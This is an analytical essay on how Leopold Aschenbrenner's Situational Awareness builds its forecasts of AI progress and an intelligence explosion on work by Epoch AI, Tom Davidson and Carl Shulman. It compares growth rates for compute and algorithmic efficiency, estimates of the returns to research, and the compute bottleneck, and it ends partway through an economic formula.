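# How Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI forecasts draw on Epoch AI, Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman

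## The essay and the three sources it draws on

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) is a 165-page essay on how soon AI will match human experts and how quickly it will then far surpass them. Aschenbrenner published it online on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). Two months earlier, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had dismissed him from a team that worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The essay reached investors, policymakers and national security officials (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*), while most long essays on AI risk find only a few specialist readers.

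An expert in AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken what was already "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it very well. Much of the essay's material had appeared before, in print or on the air. His growth rates come largely from the research group Epoch AI, and his account of what happens once AI can do AI research follows earlier work by Tom Davidson and Carl Shulman.

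### From more computing power to superintelligence

In the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner compares two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and concedes that the comparison is rough. He then estimates how much the inputs to AI grew over those four years and how much they should grow by the end of 2027. If they grow by about as much again, he expects a similar jump in ability.

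Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, and it improves as researchers find better designs and training methods. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

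Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and, a few years later, another with 10^26. Compute has grown tenfold, or 1 OOM. If its researchers have meanwhile learned to get the old performance from a third of the compute, that adds about 0.5 OOM. The second model's effective compute is then 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the earlier methods, which is thirty times the first model's, or about 1.5 OOMs. Because the factors multiply, their OOMs add, so Aschenbrenner can forecast by extending straight lines and summing them.

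Aschenbrenner leaves out of the sum what he calls "unhobbling", meaning gains beyond those of a better base model that come from further training on human feedback, tools such as a web browser, or letting the model reason step by step before it answers. If the company in the example lets its second model write out its working on a mathematics problem, effective compute stays at thirty times the first model's, but the model solves problems it would otherwise get wrong. Aschenbrenner estimates that step-by-step reasoning alone is equivalent to more than 1 OOM on mathematics and reasoning problems, though he admits that unhobbling is hard to measure on the same scale as other progress.

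Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expects another 3 to 6 over the following four years, with a best guess of about 5, a 100,000-fold increase. He also expects unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents that can work on a project alone for weeks in that time. He concludes that it is "strikingly plausible" that models will do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. Elsewhere in the chapter he goes further and expects AGI by that date, meaning AI that can do basically every job a person could do remotely. The rest of his argument depends only on the narrower claim about AI research.

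In the second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates how many artificial researchers the world's chips could run. By 2027 he expects the equivalent of tens of millions of A100s, an Nvidia AI chip that cost about a dollar an hour to use. A dollar bought about 33,000 tokens (fragments of words) from a version of GPT-4, so those chips could produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which makes the chips equivalent to roughly 200 million people. He sets half the chips aside for experiments, leaving 100 million. The calculation assumes that a token from a far more capable model will cost about what a GPT-4 token cost in 2024. Aschenbrenner does not rely on the exact figure, and even a much smaller one would far exceed the few hundred researchers at a leading company.

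Aschenbrenner expects this roughly million-fold increase in research effort to speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold. Algorithmic efficiency has been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a decade of progress is about five orders of magnitude, and he thinks automated researchers could deliver that in a year or less. He expects a much smaller increase in speed than in effort mainly because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and this "experiment compute" would not grow along with the number of researchers. Ideas also get harder to find, and the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate. Even so, his main expectation is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, accelerating progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. This would take AI from automating AI research to superintelligence, far surpassing people at roughly all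 cognitive tasks, in about a year, or at most a few.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers can estimate past growth in compute and efficiency from published AI models. The step from 5 more OOMs to AI that can do a particular human job relies on the analogy with school ages, and Aschenbrenner himself says that progress could stall if developers run out of training data and can't get around the shortage. When he wrote, nobody had seen automated researchers speed up their own field, so he had to use models of economic growth for the last step. The first step draws most on Epoch AI and the last on Davidson and Shulman.

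### What the three had published by June 2024

Epoch AI collects data on the inputs to AI development. Its public database included estimates of the training compute for notable models, such as about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, a fivefold range, or 0.7 OOM. Epoch's researchers had also estimated how fast algorithms improve, first for image recognition and then for language models. They had surveyed techniques such as tool use and found gains on many benchmarks equivalent to 5 to 30 times more compute. They had also written about whether the returns to software research were high enough for an intelligence explosion.

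Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. (He has since become a senior research fellow at Forethought.) In June 2023 he published a four-part report on what he calls takeoff speed. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He treats the problem as a journey with a distance and a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from the weaker AI to the stronger, and his best guess is 4 OOMs, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. For the speed, he breaks down the effective compute of the largest training run:

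effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Each of the three factors grows as people invest more in it. As AI takes over more research tasks, software and hardware improve faster, so AI can take over the next tasks sooner. A simple version of the calculation without that feedback gives eight years, while Davidson's median with it is about three. His best guess is that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year.

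Davidson defines effective compute slightly differently from Aschenbrenner. Davidson includes all algorithmic progress, with 2020 as the base year, whereas Aschenbrenner excludes unhobbling. An OOM in Davidson's report can therefore include gains that Aschenbrenner would count separately, so comparing the two forecasts requires adjusting for this difference.

Most people encountered Shulman's argument through a 2023 podcast interview, which Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but he kept such a low profile that this was only his second podcast. In it, he compares how fast a technology improves with how fast its research workforce has to grow to keep it improving. He found that capability had doubled faster than the workforce for both computer chips and AI software. If AI could do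 the research that people have had to do so far, each doubling of computing performance would also roughly double the number of workers. That would more than offset the rising difficulty of the research, so the next doubling would come sooner. He said he had done an early version of this analysis ten years before at MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk.

He expected software gains to come first, because better software can run at once on every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards.

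### Data, support and influence

Of the three sources, Epoch AI is the easiest to trace in Aschenbrenner's essay. He reprints its compute estimates in a table and shows its charts of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. He names it as the source each time, so readers can look up the numbers and judge them. Epoch's figures cover the past, and Aschenbrenner extends them to 2027 himself.

Aschenbrenner considers the objection that AI progress might fizzle out as ideas get harder to find. He answers it with a rough calculation of his own, then cites Davidson and Shulman in support, writing that they "come to similar conclusions". He adds that Epoch AI's recent work also favours explosive growth, so he draws on Epoch here for support as well as data. In the full copy of the essay, the sentence about the two men links only to Davidson's report, though a link to Shulman's interview appears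 earlier in the discussion. A few pages before this passage, Aschenbrenner says that "thorough economic modeling work" backs his story, and that link also leads to Davidson's report. Much of the support therefore comes from one report, which is mainly about the run-up to AGI. Davidson wrote that the stretch from AGI to superintelligence, the one at issue in this chapter, "has not been my main focus".

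Personal influence is harder to trace. At the front of the essay, Aschenbrenner thanks Shulman and eight other named people, including Patel, for "formative discussions", but he does not say which ideas came from whom. Still, parts of the essay closely resemble Shulman's interview with Patel. Shulman had described tens of millions of chips, each doing the work of forty or more people, as a jump from tens of thousands of workers to hundreds of millions. He said these workers would never stop for the night, would have read every published book, and could have more experience than any human career allows. Aschenbrenner's automated researchers have all of these advantages. Aschenbrenner could also have encountered these ideas second-hand, since Patel said when introducing Shulman that many earlier guests had credited Shulman with their biggest ideas, especially about the intelligence explosion.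 He brought knowledge of his own too, having worked with the same kind of growth model in his economics research. Goldman reports that Shulman later became director of research at the hedge fund that Aschenbrenner launched alongside the essay.

### How far their agreement counts

The sources also drew on one another. Davidson thanks Shulman "especially for introducing many of the core ideas" of his report. He also thanks Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at Epoch for writing the code of his model, and Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* confirms that Epoch staff coded the model and ran the simulations. Davidson thanks 27 people for feedback, including Aschenbrenner, as well as Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose estimate of progress in image recognition Aschenbrenner uses. Shulman took his figures for hardware, spending and algorithms from Epoch. He mentioned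 that Epoch had received grants from Open Philanthropy, which he advised and which employed Davidson.

Aschenbrenner reports that Davidson and Shulman reached similar conclusions, but he had commented on Davidson's report before publication, and Shulman had supplied many of its core ideas. There is nothing improper in this, since few people worked on these questions and they could be expected to read each other's drafts. Being among the 27 also does not imply agreement.

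If three studies each have a one-in-five chance of being wrong and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if all three depend on a single premise that has a one-in-five chance of being false, they will all be wrong at least 20% of the time, and comparing their conclusions won't reveal the error.

Shulman, Davidson and Aschenbrenner all take from growth economics the idea that research gets harder at a rate that can be estimated from the past, and all three treat AI as a substitute for human researchers in the equations. Their arguments all weaken if past trends are a poor guide to research done by AI, or if a shortage of compute for experiments limits progress much more than they assume. Shulman and Aschenbrenner also used Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress in image recognition. Epoch later estimated a similar rate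 for language models, which gives the first estimate some support but isn't an independent check, since the same group produced both.

The agreement still has some value. Davidson stated his assumptions as explicit parameters, and Epoch AI put the model on a public website where anyone can adjust them and see how the results change. Epoch also ran the model on 10,000 samples of the parameters. A tenth of the runs gave a takeoff of under a year, and another tenth gave one of more than twelve years. Epoch's estimates of training compute don't depend on Shulman's feedback argument.

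## Growth in effective compute and the use of Epoch AI's figures

Aschenbrenner uses a growth rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or roughly threefold, for both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. He takes both trends from Epoch AI. Epoch's figure for compute is somewhat higher than his, and its figures for algorithms are slightly lower.

In May 2024, a month before the essay came out, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* put the growth of training compute at 4 to 5 times a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOM. Epoch's researchers measured the trend in several ways. Among models in the top ten for compute at release, growth averaged 5.3-fold a year from 2010 but slowed to about 4.2-fold after 2018. As a check, they projected compute forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Fourfold yearly growth gives 10^25 FLOP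 and fivefold gives 3 × 10^25; they estimated that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. Over four years, Aschenbrenner's rate multiplies compute by 100, and Epoch's by about 250 to 600.

Aschenbrenner thinks the best data on algorithmic progress come from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used to test image recognition. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, or 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months for the halving time. Aschenbrenner writes that four years of progress cut the compute needed by a factor of about 100, but halving every nine months for four years cuts it by a factor of about 40.

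Language models improved at a similar pace. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every 8 months, with an interval of about 5 to 14 months. The difference between their central estimate of 0.45 OOM a year and Aschenbrenner's 0.5 is negligible.

Davidson assumed much slower growth. His simple calculation without feedback covers 4 OOMs in eight years, so hardware, spending and algorithms together add about 0.5 OOM a year, half of Aschenbrenner's total. Anson Ho, first author of the language-model paper, mentions one reason for a lower rate in Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Developers may make the fastest progress on whatever benchmarks measure, so benchmark results can overstate progress elsewhere. Davidson had used a similar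 argument to justify a lower rate for software.

| Quantity | Source | Estimate | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Aschenbrenner | about 3x a year | 0.5 |
| Training compute | Epoch AI | 4–5x a year | 0.6–0.7 |
| Algorithms | Aschenbrenner | about 3x a year | 0.5 |
| Algorithms, images | Erdil and Besiroglu | halving every 9 months (4–25) | 0.4 (0.14–0.9) |
| Algorithms, language | Ho and colleagues | halving every 8 months (5–14) | 0.45 (0.26–0.72) |
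| Compute and algorithms | Aschenbrenner | about 10x a year | 1.0 |
| Compute and algorithms | Davidson, without feedback | 4 OOMs in 8 years | 0.5 |

### How Epoch estimated progress in language models

Nobody can read the rate of algorithmic progress directly off a list of models, because newer models usually have both better algorithms and more compute. Ho and colleagues separated the two statistically. They began with a known scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (how badly it predicts the next piece of text) from its size and its training data:

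loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model could remove, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from data. Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so that a 2022 model counts as larger than a 2016 model with the same number of parameters.

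They fitted this equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using published and new test results on standard collections of text. They compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit. The fitted equation gives the doubling times of effective size and effective data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the other two. For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

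The method has weaknesses, several of which Ho and colleagues point out. Developers adopted new algorithms at the same time as larger computers, which makes their effects hard to separate. The equation also can't distinguish a better algorithm from cleaner training text. The central estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, but Ho and colleagues did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

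The uncertainty has since grown. Ho's review still puts the 2024 paper's central estimate at about threefold a year, but with updated data the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, or 0.2 to 1.8 OOMs a year. Aschenbrenner warned that the language estimate had wider error bars than the one for images. His figure of 0.5 OOMs a year is a fair reading of the central estimate, but the data would also fit a rate less than half or more than three times that.

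### Adding up the years to 2027

Over four years, Aschenbrenner's growth rates for compute and algorithms add up to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), 2 from each. Epoch's central rates add up to 4.2 to 4.6 OOMs, with 2.4 to 2.8 from compute and 1.8 from algorithms. Aschenbrenner's best guess for the end of 2027 is higher than both totals, at about 5 OOMs, within a range of 3 to 6.

The difference comes from compute. Aschenbrenner expects 1 to 3 OOMs from algorithms, with a best guess of 2. For compute, he reasons from planned spending instead of his trend line. He considers 2 more OOMs very likely, which would take a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He calls 3 plausible, citing a rumour that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a cluster costing over $100 billion. Adding the low ends of the two ranges gives his total of 3 OOMs, and adding the high ends gives his total of 6. With 2 OOMs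 from algorithms, a total of 5 requires the full 3 from compute, or 0.75 OOM a year over four years. That is faster than Epoch's trend, although the yearly rate in his own trend line is slower than Epoch's.

The extra OOM matters because Aschenbrenner's argument depends on another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which was 4.5 to 6 OOMs. His own trend lines give 4 OOMs, which is too few, and only the top of Epoch's range of 4.2 to 4.6 is enough. The earlier jump was unusually large because OpenAI went from a small experiment to a whole data centre between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which Aschenbrenner describes as a one-off.

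Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs by the end of 2027 is reasonable, even though "four years" of the trends he cites would not produce it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about four and three-quarter years before that date. Over that period, Epoch's central rates give 5.0 to 5.5 OOMs, and his own give about 4.8.

A more serious problem is that the two trends may not be independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and others trained language models at several sizes to compare the LSTM, a design common before 2017, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When they extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, the switch to transformers accounted for 72% of the total efficiency gain (measured in OOMs),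 and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the rest.

If that is right, much of what Epoch measured as steady algorithmic progress came from applying a few inventions at ever larger scale. Slower growth in compute would then also slow the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and Aschenbrenner extrapolates both trends. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because Gundlach's team ran no experiment above 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated its results by about five orders of magnitude.

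### Algorithms against compute, and the case for unhobbling

Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic progress "probably a similarly important driver of progress" to compute. That matches what Erdil and Besiroglu found for image recognition. In Epoch's paper on language models, Ho and colleagues found a smaller role for algorithms, attributing 60–95% of the gains to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. They averaged each factor's share over the different orders in which the factors could be added, since the order affects how much credit each one gets. In a rougher calculation, they multiplied the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency since 2014 by a million-fold gain in compute, and attributed just under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute to compute itself.

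Aschenbrenner's own figures agree with Epoch's paper better than his claim does. From GPT-2 to GPT-4 he counts about 3.5 to 4 OOMs of compute and 1 to 2 of algorithmic efficiency, so algorithms supplied between a fifth and just over a third of the total. Another of his calculations gives algorithms a larger share. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had, despite being far more capable, and he infers from this that algorithms supplied perhaps half the growth in effective compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he calls this calculation naive, because prices also reflect savings in running a model that don't make training cheaper.

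The claim is easier to defend if algorithms include unhobbling, which Epoch's paper deliberately excludes. Aschenbrenner says that algorithmic progress and unhobbling together may account for a majority of recent gains. To support this he cites Epoch's survey of unhobbling techniques, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which reports gains of 5 to 30 times. Tom Davidson was its lead author, so here too Aschenbrenner's sources overlap. The survey covers techniques such as tool use, better prompts and choosing the best of several answers. For each one, Davidson and his colleagues estimated a "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Epoch AI's summary gives a slightly narrower range, 5 to 20 times, at less than 1% of the cost of training.

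A gain of 5 to 30 times is 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs, which is about the size of Aschenbrenner's estimate for algorithmic efficiency between GPT-2 and GPT-4 but well below the 3.5 to 4 OOMs from compute. He calls the gains from unhobbling roughly comparable to both. Several techniques would have to work together to match compute, and the survey gives no reason to think that their gains simply multiply. Davidson and colleagues found that different techniques help with different tasks. A web browser, for example, helps a model look up a fact but may do little for a proof. The survey shows that unhobbling was cheap and often powerful, but its figures are not yearly rates, so it can't show that another 1 or 2 OOMs would arrive every few years.

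His other evidence has the same limitation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that better training after the base model, together with tools and other supporting software, raised GPT-4's success on a set of tasks from 5% to nearly 40%, but nobody knows how much compute would have produced the same gain. Aschenbrenner also suggested that letting models think 10,000 times longer might be worth 3 OOMs of training compute, based on the trade-off in the board game Hex. Estimated gains have so far been smaller for reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. Ho's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about 1 OOM on science and mathematics benchmarks. That matches Aschenbrenner's separate estimate for step-by-step reasoning, though later models may have gained more.

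### What happened to compute by December 2026

Developers built large clusters roughly when Aschenbrenner expected. In a later chapter, he forecast that the largest training cluster would grow from about 100 megawatts in 2024 to 1 gigawatt by 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from September 2026, puts Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at 946 megawatts. That figure covers only the computing equipment, so the whole site uses more. But a company can divide a data centre between training, experiments and customers, so a gigawatt of capacity does not imply a gigawatt training run.

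The largest known training runs also kept pace for at least two years. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That is 25 times GPT-4's compute, an increase of 1.4 OOMs in 28 months, or 0.6 OOMs a year. Epoch later estimated that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

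OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, published in September 2025. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, and noted that OpenAI's projected spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Claude's developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high. At Aschenbrenner's rate of growth, a frontier model in mid-2026 would have used about 8 × 10^26 operations. Most Claude models released that year therefore used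 less than about an eighth of that amount, and at most 0.7 OOM more than GPT-4. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, Kaplan's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

Anthropic may be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic's statement also covers only most of its models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in the LessWrong discussion that the largest could have used more. He guesses that its next large training run, in 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOPs. That would be 1.9 OOMs above GPT-4, almost exactly what Aschenbrenner considered very likely by the end of that year.

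Anthropic's spending on compute grew about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected training runs to grow. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, November 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that this spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an increase of nearly two orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner was right that companies would pay for a huge increase in computing power, but much less of it went into each model's final training run than he assumed.

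### Faster algorithms made up the difference

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities, and outside estimates of its pace have risen too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, December 2025) put the gain in efficiency at about 6-fold a year, or 0.8 OOM, compared with Aschenbrenner's 0.5. Two other methods in the same paper gave 10-fold and 20-fold. Ho's best guess in 2026 was 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lay between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

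These figures are broader than Aschenbrenner's 0.5 because they include some gains from later training, which he would count as unhobbling. MIRI's estimate also concerns how little compute a developer needs to match a level of ability that someone has already reached. That can be much easier than reaching it first, since a smaller model can be trained on a larger one's answers. Better training data probably explains a good part of the gain. Ho thinks it accounts for recent progress better than inventions that need ever more compute, because models kept improving while training compute grew little.

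By a rough calculation, Aschenbrenner's two rates add about 3.3 OOMs of effective compute from March 2023 to mid-2026, half from compute and half from algorithms. A Claude model trained on 10^26 FLOP gained 0.7 OOM from compute. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, algorithms added another 2.5, for a total of 3.2. That is close to Aschenbrenner's total, but nearly four-fifths of it comes from algorithms. With Epoch's older threefold rate, the total would be only about 2.3, and with Ho's tenfold guess it would be about 4.

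Test results favour the higher figures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so some of it counts as unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner left out of his sum.

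## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Better AI software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. Aschenbrenner, Davidson and Shulman all expect this loop to speed up. Whether it does depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Economists summarise this in a number called the returns to research, or r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

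If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.41 times as much work as the one before. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling also lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71 times as long. If r is 1.25, the work grows 1.74-fold and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With an r of 0.8, for example, the work grows 2.38-fold and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last.

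Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the standard equation behind this reasoning:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once, and r is λ/β. The doubling times above assume that λ is 1, so progress at any moment is proportional to labour. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower, and progress speeds up or slows down more gradually for the same r.

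If r is fixed above 1, the equation gives infinite progress in a finite time. No real technology can do that, so r must eventually fall below 1. The practical question is whether r starts above 1 and stays there long enough to matter.

### From chips to software

In his interview with Patel, Shulman began with computer chips because they had the best data. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economics paper he used, covers a period in which computing per dollar improved a million-fold while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. That is about 20 doublings of computing per dollar for just over four doublings of research effort, or, in Shulman's words, "four to five doublings of compute per doubling of labor inputs". AI running on the improved chips could easily supply the extra labour.

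Davidson fitted a similar model to spending on research. He found that each doubling of cumulative spending produced about 5 doublings of hardware performance, but only about 1.25 doublings for software. He called his estimate of software spending "shaky". He also deliberately assumed slow software progress, with efficiency doubling every 2.5 years, although most measurements he knew of gave one to two years. A doubling time of one year, with the same spending, would have raised his software figure to about 3.

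The figure for chips can't stand in for the one for software, because ideas may not run out at the same rate in both technologies. The inputs differ too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that research spending pays for equipment as well as people, so measuring input by spending gives a higher r than measuring it by labour alone. An r of 5 would shorten each doubling by more than 40%, while an r of 1.25 would shorten it by only 13% and leave little room for error.

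For software, Shulman cited work by Tamay Besiroglu suggesting that the research workforce took several years to double, while algorithmic progress doubled effective compute in less time. He also warned that some apparent software progress happens only because researchers have more compute for experiments, and that any input AI can't supply will eventually become a bottleneck. Both warnings became central to the later dispute.

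In 2024, Epoch AI published estimates of r for several kinds of software. Its best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change. Epoch measured research effort by the number of tests, and converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced it. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1 but is more likely below it.

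For the other fields they had only an average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers, so each estimate rests on effectively a single data point. All the central values are above 1, but none by a statistically significant margin.

| Technology | Source | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Shulman | 4–5 |
| Computer hardware | Davidson | about 5 |
| AI software | Davidson | about 1.25 |
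| Chess program | Epoch AI | 0.83 (roughly 0.5–1.1) |
| Linear programming | Epoch AI | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Epoch AI | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | Epoch AI | 1.6 |
| Logic-problem solvers | Epoch AI | 3.5 |

"Efficiency" also means different things in these fields. A chess program that needs less computing time resembles an AI researcher that takes less computing to run. But the image recognition figure measures the computing needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a model needs, so neither translates directly into a number of AI researchers.

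### Aschenbrenner's estimate

Aschenbrenner makes his own rough calculation in *From AGI to Superintelligence*. On his trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms become 100 times as efficient in four years. He guesses that the number of people doing relevant work at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold in that time, from tens to hundreds. Two orders of magnitude of progress from one of effort implies an r of 2. A 100-fold gain in efficiency would supply 100 times as many automated researchers, but the next 100-fold gain would need only ten times as many, so he concludes that progress could sustain itself.

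The result depends heavily on the guess about headcount. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a figure of about 2.4-fold a year for the growth in lab staff since the release of ChatGPT. Growth at that rate, about thirtyfold in four years, would reduce Aschenbrenner's r to 1.3. One lab's headcount is also a poor match for the progress he is trying to explain, which came from the whole field. The leading labs probably grew faster than academic research did, so counting everyone might raise r again.

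A bigger problem is that Aschenbrenner credits people with all of the progress, although they also had far more compute for experiments each year. Suppose that people and experiment compute contribute equally, so that multiplying either by 100 multiplies total research input by 10. Suppose also that experiment compute grew 100-fold in four years, as training compute did on his trend line. Research input then grew about 32-fold, rather than the tenfold he gets by counting only people, and r is 1.33 when both grow. In an explosion driven by software alone, the stock of chips stays fixed and only labour grows. That halves the effective r to 0.67, and progress slows down. With the same growth figures, the effective r stays above 1 only if compute has less than a third of the weight.

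Aschenbrenner has a second argument that doesn't require r to exceed 1. He expects a million-fold rise in research effort, and a one-off increase that large could produce a long burst of progress even if the process later died out. If labour were the only input and r were 0.8, a million-fold rise in cumulative research would improve efficiency by 4.8 orders of magnitude, almost the five he forecasts. This is a good argument, and it makes the exact value of r less important than much of the debate implies. But it also depends on labour being able to speed up research without more compute.

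He also overstates Epoch's support when he says its work concludes that the returns to algorithmic research favour explosive growth. Epoch called it "very plausible" that r exceeds 1 for software, but it gave the most weight to the chess result, which it described as weak evidence against an explosion. Its researchers concluded that the data did not provide "strong evidence for the possibility of a software singularity", partly because software may depend on improving hardware. They did think growth was likely to accelerate if AI automated research and the stock of compute also grew. But Aschenbrenner cites them in a passage about an explosion "purely from algorithmic gains", a claim they support much less strongly.

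### How far a shortage of compute would slow research

Aschenbrenner says limited compute for experiments is probably the most important bottleneck. He gets a tenfold speed-up by assuming that automated researchers could use the available compute at least ten times as well as people do.

He gives several reasons. Researchers usually test ideas on small models and extrapolate to large ones, and the original transformer was trained on only eight chips in a few days. Automated researchers could check their code exhaustively before running anything. Colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. AI trained on the results of millions of experiments might also learn to predict which ones were worth running. Each gain in efficiency would also reduce the compute needed for further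 experiments.

The colleagues' informal estimate is the closest thing Aschenbrenner has to direct evidence for the 10x claim. Small experiments can also mislead. Gundlach's team found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale, so a researcher who tested it only on very small models would have underrated it. Careful extrapolation might have revealed the trend, but it would still have required experiments at several sizes.

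Situational Awareness calls James Bradbury's version of the objection perhaps the most compelling. Bradbury, a friend of Aschenbrenner's, points out that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. He thinks this is because academics don't have enough compute. If so, adding millions of automated researchers without adding chips might achieve little.

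Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are comparable in quality to lab researchers, that most did not work on language models until recently, and that they lack the labs' accumulated knowledge. He argues that automated researchers would have that knowledge and could work much faster. He adds that Google DeepMind is rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI without making much faster algorithmic progress. These replies weaken the comparison with academics, but they don't show that compute is unimportant. The DeepMind example is limited as evidence because it relies on a rumour and the two companies differ in many other ways.

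Economists have a standard formula for inputs that can only partly replace each other. With equal weights on compute and labour, it is:

research speed = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

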